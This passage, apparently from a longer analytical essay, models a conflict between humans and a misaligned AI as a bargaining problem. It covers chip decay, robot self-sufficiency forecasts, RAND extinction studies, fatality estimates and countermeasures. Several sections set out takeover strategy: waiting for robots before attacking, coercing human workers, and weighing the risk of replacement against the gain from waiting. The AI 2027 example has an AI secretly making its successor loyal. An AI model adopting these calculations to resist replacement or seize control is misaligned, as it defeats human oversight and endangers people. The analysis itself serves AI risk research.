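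Actual replacements were rarer still in a smaller cluster. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running 128 older GPUs for a year. Only eight of the 58 incidents required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Replacing one GPU out of 128 gives an f of 0.8%.

Other sources point to faster decay. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, 58.7% of them caused by GPU problems. At that rate, GPU faults would disable about 10% of the GPUs in a year, again assuming every fault was fatal. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Without repairs, a rate of 2% a month would disable more than a fifth of the hardware in a year.

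*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of chips are lost each year, because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That seems too pessimistic for chips in general. In the records used by *SSH-Net* (2026), 4,220 of 19,319 Titan GPUs (about 22%) had one of the two kinds of failure it studies. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived for three years. He also quotes the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. But Titan had people maintaining it, and its GPUs needed three rounds of rework in nearly seven years, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020).

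One failed GPU can also disable the others in its server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a machine in one of Google's data centres has more than 100 replaceable parts, and that the whole machine stops when one fails. If each GPU failure in the 3.3% estimate disabled a server of eight GPUs, and nobody repaired it, the AI would lose about 23.5% of its servers a year.

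| Share lost per year | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPUs replaced in *DumpsterCluster* | 96% | 92% | 85% | 86 years |
| 3.3% | Salpekar and colleagues, GPU faults | 85% | 71% | 51% | 21 years |
| 10% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, GPU faults | 59% | 35% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 23.5% | Salpekar and colleagues, each fault disabling a server | 26% | 7% | 0.5% | 2.6 years |
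| 30% | *GATE* | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.9 years |

The formula assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which is doubtful after about a decade. The difference between 3.3% and 23.5% still shows how much repairs matter. An AI with robots that could swap parts between broken machines might keep most of its chips for ten years, while one without them could lose three quarters of its servers in five years.

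### Rebuilding the chip industry

Making new chips would take an AI the longest to learn. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because what thousands of people in Taiwan know would be lost, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

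An AI would have few places to learn how to make advanced chips. In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. An AI could fall back on simpler chips, which would be easier to make but would run slower and use more power.

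Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, doubts that unwritten knowledge would hold an AI back for so long. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to train AI systems in these skills. Even without such training, a system that was intelligent enough could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error in a chip factory uses up materials and machine time, and an AI whose power supply was failing could do little of it.

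For an AI that values the distant future, whether it can rebuild the industry matters far more than how fast its chips fail. Suppose it loses 3.3% of its chips a year and has a yearly discount factor γ of 0.99. If it can never replace them, its remaining output is worth

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − f)) = 0.01 / 0.0427 ≈ 0.23

of what a fleet of constant size would be worth, a loss of 77%. If it restores the whole fleet after ten years, it loses only about 1.3%, and after fifty years about 19%. These figures leave out the growth it would miss while rebuilding, and they assume it can keep the power on. But they suggest that worn-out chips would deter a patient AI only if it doubted that it could ever make new ones.

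### Automation in late 2026

Few people work inside data centres. An AI site usually has between 15 and 300 workers, according to an industry analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which is costing about US$50 billion, should have around 1,000 permanent jobs. These figures leave out everyone who supplies the electricity, spare parts and chips.

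Software has taken over more of the diagnosis of broken machines than of their physical repair. HardwareDx, Google's diagnostic system, had been running for six months on more than 50 clusters when Wen and colleagues described it in November 2026. It cut the downtime of GPU machines by 18.3%. The system identifies the faulty part and prescribes a repair, which a technician then carries out. The hardest cases still go to human experts.

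Robots are starting to do the simplest physical tasks. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing several models at different sites on jobs such as switching machines off and on and connecting network cables. The headline's claim that robots could take over 80% of the human workload comes from one worker's fears, and Meta has not shown that they can do so. Hyperscale Data is buying 143 humanoid robots from the Chinese firm Agibot for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The first 30 are to learn by working alongside people.

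Cheaper robots are on the way, and the incentive to use them is strong. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. It calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That calculation assumes the robot can do the person's job and doesn't break down, and Lee doubts both assumptions. He thinks current robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and that a robot needing factory repairs every week would not be worth buying. He also suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that people remain there mainly to deal with malfunctions.

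### When AI could sustain itself

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories, mines and power stations to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The ability to do the physical work would not be enough, because if people were still the ones building power stations, an AI that could in principle take over might not manage to build the robots in time.

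She thinks AI might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, his median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years but lacked the bodies. Even after engineers build a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap and reliable copies.

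Cotra's forecast would require a fast but possible increase in robot production. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Whether that is enough depends on how much work other machines do. Today's humanoids aren't yet useful enough to count, so the doubling may not have begun. Cotra also considers a route without large robots, in which a far more intelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to rule this out, while Lee suspects it might take decades of research.

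Other estimates fall between these two. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond AI's improvement of its own software could take five to 20 years. Any such estimate depends partly on how much of the economy the AI needs. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, since somebody has to mine the ore and move it around the world.

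The most important threshold may come before full self-sufficiency. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI will probably direct human workers in real time before factories become fully autonomous, because directing workers requires only better software. Cotra asks whether a few thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could then do whatever the robots couldn't. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions, because the awkward last 1% of each job has to be done in mines, in crawl spaces and on telephone poles all over the world. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Nobody has worked out the number carefully, and she would like someone to track it over time.

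### Taking over without killing everyone

Heninger's argument is about an AI that kills everyone, but an AI that took control and kept people at work could avoid most of the losses he describes. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and hold power while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Several replies to Heninger's essay on the forum LessWrong make the same point, and one commenter expects the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some humans around for generations.

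An AI that wins a war loses much less if it makes the survivors work for it than if it kills everyone. For example, an AI with an independence of 0.3 keeps 30% of its output if it kills everyone. If it instead makes the survivors deliver two thirds of their former contribution, it keeps 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%. Its loss falls from 70% to about 23%, and the lowest share it would accept in a deal rises by the same 47 percentage points.

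How much the AI could extract would depend on whether people could withhold their work. Force might be enough for jobs that a guard can easily check, such as moving boxes. It would work less well for maintaining a chip factory, where a resentful engineer can do expensive damage that looks like an accident. Paying workers would avoid some of this damage, and most might not even know that their orders came from an AI. Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under such an arrangement, but the AI would need only enough people to do the work. Cotra says that as the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing collaborators could be enough.

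Dependence also gives little protection against an AI that doesn't understand its own position. Another LessWrong commenter imagines a system just capable enough to seize computers, communications and power, but not to foresee the consequences. It does enormous harm, then finds that it needs maintenance and that nobody is left to provide it. The conflict would be as damaging as Heninger says, but the prospect of that damage wouldn't deter an AI that failed to foresee it.

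### A reason to wait

An AI that foresees this problem could postpone its attack. In the ending of AI 2027 in which the United States races ahead, a misaligned superintelligence helps the government industrialise quickly and builds a large robot workforce. The AI releases a biological weapon only once it has enough robots to manage without people. It reaches superintelligence in December 2027 and attacks in mid-2030, about two and a half years later.

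The scenario undermines Heninger's reply that people would notice an AI practising for independence. People in it do notice, but they welcome it because they want rapid automation. Agent-4, an earlier system, has no reason to escape from its data centre, since good behaviour will earn it more responsibility and the job of designing its successor. As robots make the economy richer, they also steadily reduce what the AI would lose by killing everyone.

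Waiting is risky for the AI, however, if its developers might replace it before it acts. Suppose it could win a war today but would keep only 30% of the prize, whereas in five years it could win and keep everything. With a 5% chance of replacement each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years, so waiting is worth 0.77 of the prize and fighting now is worth 0.3. Waiting remains the better choice unless the yearly risk exceeds about 21%. (This ignores discounting and assumes that peace in the meantime is worth nothing in itself.) Developers now replace their leading models more often than once every five years, so the risk to any one model is very high. Agent-4 reduces this risk by secretly making its successor loyal to itself. An AI that couldn't do the same might have to choose between attacking early, and losing much of the prize, and not attacking at all.

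The delay also helps humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives new powers to only one side. He thinks a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed if people spent those years using advanced AI to improve their defences.

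## Physical destruction and who would bear it

A biological attack like the one in AI 2027 would kill people and leave the machines running. Bombing an automated data centre would deprive an AI of computing power, possibly without killing anyone. Because the damage can be so uneven, it makes sense to count the humans' losses (c_H) and the AI's (c_A) separately. Nobody has measured either, because no such war has happened. The available figures come from records of other disasters, models of hypothetical ones, and guesses.

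### Could a fight kill everyone?

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

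Vermeer says that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

The team was less certain about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone they reached, but that the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. It could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

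The last scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but the mass production of far more potent greenhouse gases might not. The report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how an AI would help bring it about.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

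- the objective of doing so;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

On the last requirement, Vermeer's team concluded, as Heninger did, that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

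These findings are judgements based on physical quantities such as warhead numbers and population size. Vermeer's team saw little value in attempts to estimate the probability of extinction.

Critics say the study underrates the danger. Ruling out one method and doubting two others doesn't show that a more capable AI couldn't think of something else. By the study's own account, an AI could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the places a pandemic had spared. A more basic criticism is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed around 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's roughly nine million people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could kill the remaining people later, by any method and at any speed.

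This criticism is a reason to think humans could lose more easily than RAND implies, and so to raise p. But it is also a reason to lower the estimate of what the fighting would destroy, because most people and most infrastructure would survive a war that ended in early surrender. Such a war would leave less room for a deal than a fight to the death, unless the AI went on to kill its captives.

### Deaths short of extinction

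In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of literal extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. He counts as deaths cases where the AI drastically alters people's minds without their consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

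More than half of these deaths come from what the AI does after it has won. If it expands its industry as fast as it can, it may destroy the environment people live in. Greenblatt expects this to kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of extinction. An AI that cared about people even slightly could prevent it, since keeping them alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that an AI would care at least that much and that this would be enough to save them.

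The takeover itself is the other large cause of death. If industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI might want people dead. Together with the risk from industrial expansion, these make up his 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, so the average death toll is roughly half of all people.

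A commenter on Greenblatt's notes shares many of his intuitions but puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. If that is right, industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone after most takeovers. A comment on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is closer to Greenblatt, putting the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. All of these are guesses. They differ largely over whether an AI would care slightly about people, and nobody has data on that for an AI with the power to take over.

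In the bargaining model, it matters whether people die in the fighting or after it. Deaths in the fighting belong in c_H. If a takeover killed a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, the share killed would be far larger than in World War II, which killed roughly 3% of the people then alive.

Deaths from industrial expansion happen only if humans lose. They make defeat worse for humans than simply getting none of the prize. Suppose humans value this extra loss at L, measured as a share of the prize. Fighting is then worth

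1 − p − c_H − pL

to them, so they would concede up to p + c_H + pL, and the range is wider by pL. With p = 0.6 and L = 0.2, for example, it is 0.12 wider. The least the AI would accept hardly changes, because it gains almost nothing from these deaths.

### Why a weaker AI might cause more suffering

According to a 2026 argument, a misaligned AI that is barely strong enough to win might cause more suffering than a much stronger one.

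A very capable AI would choose the quickest way to win, and the war might last hours or days. A weaker AI would have to use slower and cruder methods, which would prolong the fighting.

The other part of the argument is about what happens afterwards. A weaker AI might still need people as workers, or might use them to satisfy a distorted preference about humans that it picked up in training. The analogy is to factory farming, where people keep animals in bad conditions because they cannot yet make meat and leather as cheaply without them. With good enough technology, they would have no use for the animals. An AI that could build everything it wanted from scratch would likewise have no use for people, and might kill them quickly instead of exploiting them for decades.

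Greenblatt agrees with part of this. He expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to win reliably without doing so. He adds that an AI might kill fewer people to keep its human allies during a transition. An AI that depends on millions of workers has a strong reason to keep them alive, though not to treat them well, so deaths and suffering need not peak at the same level of capability.

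The argument assumes that the AI wins, and a weaker AI is less likely to. Suppose a weaker AI wins 20% of the time and a stronger one 90%, but a victory for the weaker AI causes three times as much suffering. The weaker AI then causes two thirds as much suffering on average (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.9). This calculation leaves out failed attempts, which could also kill many people, though a failed attempt might alert humanity in time to prevent a worse one. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that wants people to suffer. A very strong AI might also cause large-scale suffering if the workers it built were sentient.

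If the argument is right, the war would be worst at a stage when there is also a lot of room for a deal. A long, crude war would kill people, but the AI would also lose machines and time, and if it needed human workers, killing them would hurt it too. The costs of war to the AI (c_A) and to humans (c_H) would therefore both be high. A much stronger AI would suffer less damage, so it would demand more to keep the peace.

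### The damage humans would do by resisting

Some of the human losses would come from humans' own weapons. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity's survival. He chose options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer thinks its effect on an AI would be highly uncertain, and there is no practical way to test it without setting one off. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large computing sites may weaken it more. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could do enormous harm to the public and still leave many of the AI's chips intact. Other nuclear powers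 might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and military communications. It might also fail, because the internet has many redundant routes and few central points of failure, and a capable AI might find ways around the gaps. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to coordinate its destruction without the internet.

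Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools that either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or find and delete it. These would be more precise, but they are speculative and might get out of control themselves. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. If the target is known, he thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better.

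A less destructive defence is to stop the AI before it spreads. AI companies are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

People may also be slow to work out what they are fighting. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants play senior American security officials during a global cyberattack. They learn only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it. RAND reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If officials blamed another country in that first week, they might start a second war, which would add to c_H while doing the AI little harm.

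### Yardsticks from wars and blackouts

Economists and insurers have modelled several shocks that resemble parts of a conflict between humans and advanced AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated the cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan by modelling chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling financial markets. A study covered in Insurance Journal's *Extreme Solar Blackouts May Cost U.S. More Than $40 Billion Daily* (2017) looked at a solar storm that would leave two thirds of Americans without power.

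The insurance market Lloyd's has been involved in two more estimates. One, produced with researchers at Cambridge, is about a cyberattack on the American grid (summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School, 2015; Fortune, 2015). The other is about a solar storm with worldwide effects (reported in Delaney, 2025, *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact*).

All the dollar figures in the table come from these models. The right-hand column is an inference from what each shock would disable.

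| Shock | What humans would lose | What an AI would lose |
|---|---|---|
| US–China war over Taiwan | $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP | 62% of the supply of new cutting-edge logic chips, but few existing chips |
| Solar storm that blacks out two thirds of Americans | $48.5 billion a day, $7 billion of it through international supply chains | The use of affected data centres once their backup fuel runs out |
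| Cyberattack that cuts off 93 million Americans | $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version | The same, over a smaller area |
| Severe solar storm worldwide | $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion over five years | Grid power and satellite links in some places |

These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Bloomberg Economics says a Taiwan war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that relies on chips stopped production. Its later estimate, cited in The Public's *A potential war by China over Taiwan would cost the EU*, is a little over 8%. In the study of the American blackout, the direct cost of losing power averages 49% of the total, so an estimate that covered only the area without power would miss about half the damage.

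Past wars have done much more harm to the country where the fighting took place than to other countries. Ukraine's GDP fell by nearly 30% in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Bloomberg Economics assumes, based on losses in other modern conflicts, that Taiwan's GDP would fall by 40% in a war over the island, compared with 6.6% for the United States.

The models probably underestimate the harm of a worldwide war with an AI. They assume that most of the world is still at peace and can send spare parts, engineers and money. They also count only lost output, not the value of the lives lost. A war that cost 10% of one year's GDP and killed few people would be far less bad than the takeover Greenblatt imagines.

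The Taiwan example also shows that the same event can hurt the two sides at different speeds. People would feel the shortage of cars, phones and medical equipment within months. An AI would keep the chips it already had and mainly lose the chance to add more, which would be a serious loss if it was trying to grow quickly but a much smaller one otherwise.

### What the AI could lose

The AI's weights are hard to destroy. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. If a single copy survives, the AI can be restored. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that current models already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue AI would try to copy itself to any other server it could use. Running the model doesn't take much more equipment than storing it. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold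 the weights, and two ordinary servers have sixteen chips between them. Retaliation is therefore unlikely to eliminate every running copy.

An AI confined to two servers could do very little. To run factories or govern territory, it would need a great many copies working at once, and those need large data centres. These are easy to find and impossible to move, and they depend on power lines and transformers that stand in the open. An AI that lost 60% of its computing capacity would still exist, but its output would fall by about 60% until it could rebuild.

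Chip factories are even more fragile. According to Bloomberg Economics, a war over Taiwan might damage them even if nobody aimed at them, because many military targets are nearby. Cyberattacks could cut off their power, and engineers might refuse to work during a siege. These losses would matter less to an AI that could make replacements without people.

Humans could probably disable much of this hardware at the start of a conflict. Governments know where the large data centres are, and operators can switch off the power. Doing this everywhere at once would be harder. Vermeer left strikes on power and computing infrastructure out of his detailed analysis because he thought they would be difficult to carry out globally. A government can close data centres on its own territory, but bombing those in another country could start a war between humans, so an AI with computing capacity in several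 rival states might lose only part of it. The AI would be even harder to disable if it had shielded robots to make repairs, or backups that it could restore elsewhere.

Much of the hardware is also part of what the two sides would be fighting over, so humans who destroyed it would gain less by winning. The AI has reason to fear a weapon only if humans would be willing to use it. Vermeer says that an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive. Similarly, in the bargaining model, using the weapon makes sense only if it improves the war's average outcome for humans.

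Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.8, and war would cost the AI 0.05 of the prize and humans 0.10. War is then worth 0.10 to humans, and both sides prefer a deal that gives the AI between 0.75 and 0.90 of the prize. Now suppose humans acquire a weapon that would cost them another 0.15 and the AI another 0.05, but would reduce the AI's chance of winning to 0.6. War is worth 0.15 to humans if they use the weapon, which is more than without it, so their threat to use it is believable. The range of deals both sides prefer to war becomes 0.50 to 0.85, which is more than twice as wide and starts at a much lower share for the AI.

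If the same weapon reduced the AI's chance of winning only to 0.7, a war in which humans used it would be worth 0.05 to them. They would do better not to use it, and an AI that knew this would have no reason to accept a smaller share because of the weapon.

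## How large the damage is compared with the prize

The same damage to cities and data centres could destroy a tenth of everything at stake for an AI or a few billionths of it, depending on the AI's goals.

### One war under two prizes

Suppose a war destroys half of the world's industry, and the survivors rebuild it at a steady pace over ten years. Output halves at first and averages a quarter below normal over the decade, so the total loss is two and a half years of normal output. This is much worse than the damage Bloomberg Economics expects from a war over Taiwan.

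If the prize is Earth's output over the next 30 years, and output would otherwise have stayed level, the war destroys 2.5 years of that output, or 8.3% of the prize. An AI with an 80% chance of winning would then accept any share above 73.3%, and humans would concede up to 81.7%.

If the prize is everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, it includes about 20 billion galaxies, according to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Their stars give off around 4 × 10^46 watts, while humanity controls about 12 trillion watts. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, roughly three galaxies a year move out of reach, even for something leaving Earth at the speed of light. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year.

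If the war postponed departure by the full ten years, the winner would lose

10 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.000000002,

or two billionths of the prize. That is about 30 galaxies. At the same odds, the bargaining range would be two billionths wide, and both ends of it would round to 80%.

### A delay compared with a small chance of ruin

The idea of measuring the loss from delay in this way goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours means losing trillions of possible human lives. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use his title for the loss from extinction, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical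 waste*, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

Ord's figures support the same conclusion. He calculates that waiting about 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that this relative loss is what matters, however shocking the number of galaxies sounds. Bostrom and Ord were writing about human civilisation, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI that wants as much as possible of something else.

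Suppose the war also carries an illustrative 1% chance of leaving neither humans nor machines able to recover. That might happen if an AI killed everyone and then shut down because no one was left to maintain it.

| What the war does | Share of Earth's output over 30 years | Share of everything reachable in space |
|---|---|---|
| Halves industry, rebuilt in ten years | 8.3% | 0.0000002% |
| Has a 1% chance of destroying everything | 1% | 1% |
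| Both | 9.25% | 1% |

With the small prize, the chance of ruin adds little to a range of possible deals that was already wide. With the large prize, it accounts for almost the whole range, because the expected loss from it is five million times the loss from the delay. Even a one in 500 million chance of ruin would carry an expected loss as large as the ten lost years. So for an AI that wants the large prize, the room for a deal is roughly equal to the probability that a war would leave nothing for anybody.

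The proportion of reachable matter lost to delay doesn't depend much on the technology. A civilisation that could travel at only 10% of the speed of light would reach about a thousandth as much matter, but Ord finds that it would lose nearly the same proportion by waiting. The starlight wasted in the meantime probably doesn't matter much. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole could turn 5.7% of its mass into light.

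The physics of dark energy, which drives the acceleration, is less certain. Ord assumes its density stays constant. If it thinned out fast enough as space expanded, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and a delay would matter even less. If its density grew, it could eventually tear galaxies apart and leave less time to use them. Ten years would still be a tiny fraction of the time available unless that happened surprisingly soon.

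### Which goals make the large prize relevant

The second column of figures applies only to an AI that always has a use for more resources, is patient enough to value a galaxy it would reach in a billion years, and values twice the resources about twice as much.

Patience is the most demanding of these conditions. Ord calculates that reaching half of the available galaxies would take 30 billion years, even at the speed of light. If an AI discounts the future by 1% a year, something 1,000 years away is worth about 0.004% of what it would be worth now, so other galaxies are worth practically nothing to it. Faster expansion wouldn't change this, because the volume a civilisation reaches grows only with the cube of time, while the discount compounds every year.

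Suppose a war leaves the AI with nothing for ten years and then returns it to the path it was on, ten years late.

| Yearly discount | Share of the prize lost to a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| One in a million | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 65% |

(The first row counts only the lost galaxies, and the others only the discounting.) An impatient AI therefore has a strong reason to avoid a long war. Greenblatt of Redwood Research adds that impatient AIs are more likely to want deals, and that most kinds of impatience make takeover less likely, since much of the value may be gone by the time the AI wins. But an impatient AI also loses more from small delays for the sake of humans. At a 1% annual discount rate, an AI that waits one month loses about 0.08% of the prize, whereas a patient one would lose about one part in 60 billion.

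An AI with local goals has no use for other galaxies. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. If such an AI is patient, ten years is still a small loss, because Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years and a decade is one hundred-millionth of that. Damage is a large share of the prize only if the AI cares mainly about the near future or if the war permanently ruins something on Earth.

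The size of the prize also matters little to an AI whose goals are easily satisfied. An AI that wants to keep a thousand servers running safely would gain almost nothing from a second galaxy, because extra resources stop being much use to it long before that point. How much a war would harm it depends on what happens to the servers.

A real AI's goals may mix near-term and long-term concerns. Christiano suspects that most minds don't have very coherent or simple preferences, and even a slight concern for the near term would change the calculation. If a thousandth of what an AI cared about was Earth's output over the next 30 years, and the rest was galaxies, the war above would reduce what it valued by 0.001 × 8.3%, or about 0.008%. That is still small, but it is some 40,000 times the loss from the delay alone. So the range is vanishingly narrow only if the AI's goals are almost purely long-term.

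The two sides may also compare the damage from war with different prizes. Another commenter on the essay points out that most people care much more about whether they and their families survive than about who controls the galaxies. Suppose humans count only the next 30 years on Earth, the AI counts everything reachable, and a deal gives each side the same share of Earth's next 30 years as of everything reachable. At the earlier odds, the AI would accept no less than 80%, and humans would concede up to 81.7%. The range of possible deals is 1.7 percentage points wide, and almost all of it comes from what humans would give up to avoid the war.

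### Do early resources matter more?

Calling the loss from a ten-year delay tiny may seem to ignore compound growth. A factory that an AI loses today could have built other factories, which could have built more. If industry doubles every year, one factory now is worth 1,024 in ten years. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* applies this reasoning to energy. By burning the biosphere for fuel, an AI could think, design and build slightly faster, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise become too distant.

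Compounding growth increases what the AI would lose in a war, but also what it would give up by leaving resources with humans. Farming takes up about a third of the world's land, and leaving that land to humans could be a serious sacrifice for the AI in its first years, though a trivial one once it had spread through space.

This argument is powerful under the small prize. Suppose industry would have doubled every ten years without a war, growing about 7% a year. If the war halves it and it then grows at the same rate, it regains its old size in ten years, when it would otherwise have been twice as large. It stays half as large as it would have been throughout the 30 years, so the war destroys 50% of the prize instead of 8.3%. At 80% odds, the range would run from 40% to 90%.

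The argument is much weaker under the large prize, because growth eventually runs into a limit. Losing half of an industry sets it back by one doubling time. If the industry doubles every ten years, it is ten years behind, and if it doubles every year, it is one year behind. In general, losing or giving up a share s of the industry causes a delay of

D × log₂(1 / (1 − s)),

where D is the doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, conceding a tenth of all industry to humans would slow an AI by about eight weeks. Once it had filled the space available to it, those eight weeks would have cost it about three parts in 100 billion. Faster growth makes each early factory more valuable and also makes it quicker to replace.

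This reply depends on growth reaching a limit. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows that if value grew exponentially until a fixed end date, bringing progress forward would raise the value of every later moment by the same proportion. A delay would lower it in the same way, so if value doubled every ten years, a ten-year delay would halve the value of every later moment. He doubts that exponential growth could last that long, and suggests that physical limits might allow cubic growth as a civilisation spread outwards. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* prefers a logistic curve, in which a civilisation expands extremely fast and then has nowhere left to expand. The case for some limit is strong, since nothing can travel faster than light and each galaxy contains a finite amount of matter. An AI whose goals end before it reaches that limit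 would still suffer the full compounded loss from a delay.

### Setbacks that the AI cannot make up

Ord treats the future as a curve showing how much value exists at each moment, with the total value given by the area under it. A delay shifts the curve to the right. If the end date is fixed, for example by the death of the stars, a delay of δ years costs about

(v_end − v_now) × δ,

where v_now and v_end are the yearly value today and at the end. In effect, some years at the final level give way to an equal number at today's level. The loss is the same whether the future lasts a million years or a trillion. If the end moves back along with everything else, even that loss disappears.

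The loss from a permanent cut of a fraction k is instead k × v_average × T, where v_average is the average yearly value and T is the length of the future, so it grows with every year the future lasts. A patient AI that won a war but was left permanently one millionth worse off would lose 500 times as much as it would from the ten-year delay. The war might, for instance, damage the AI's goals so that all its later copies pursued something slightly different.

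The two kinds of loss differ in whether the winner eventually ends up where it would have been without the war. It can rebuild a bombed chip factory, but people killed in the war and extinct species do not come back, so much of the humans' loss is permanent even if industry recovers completely.

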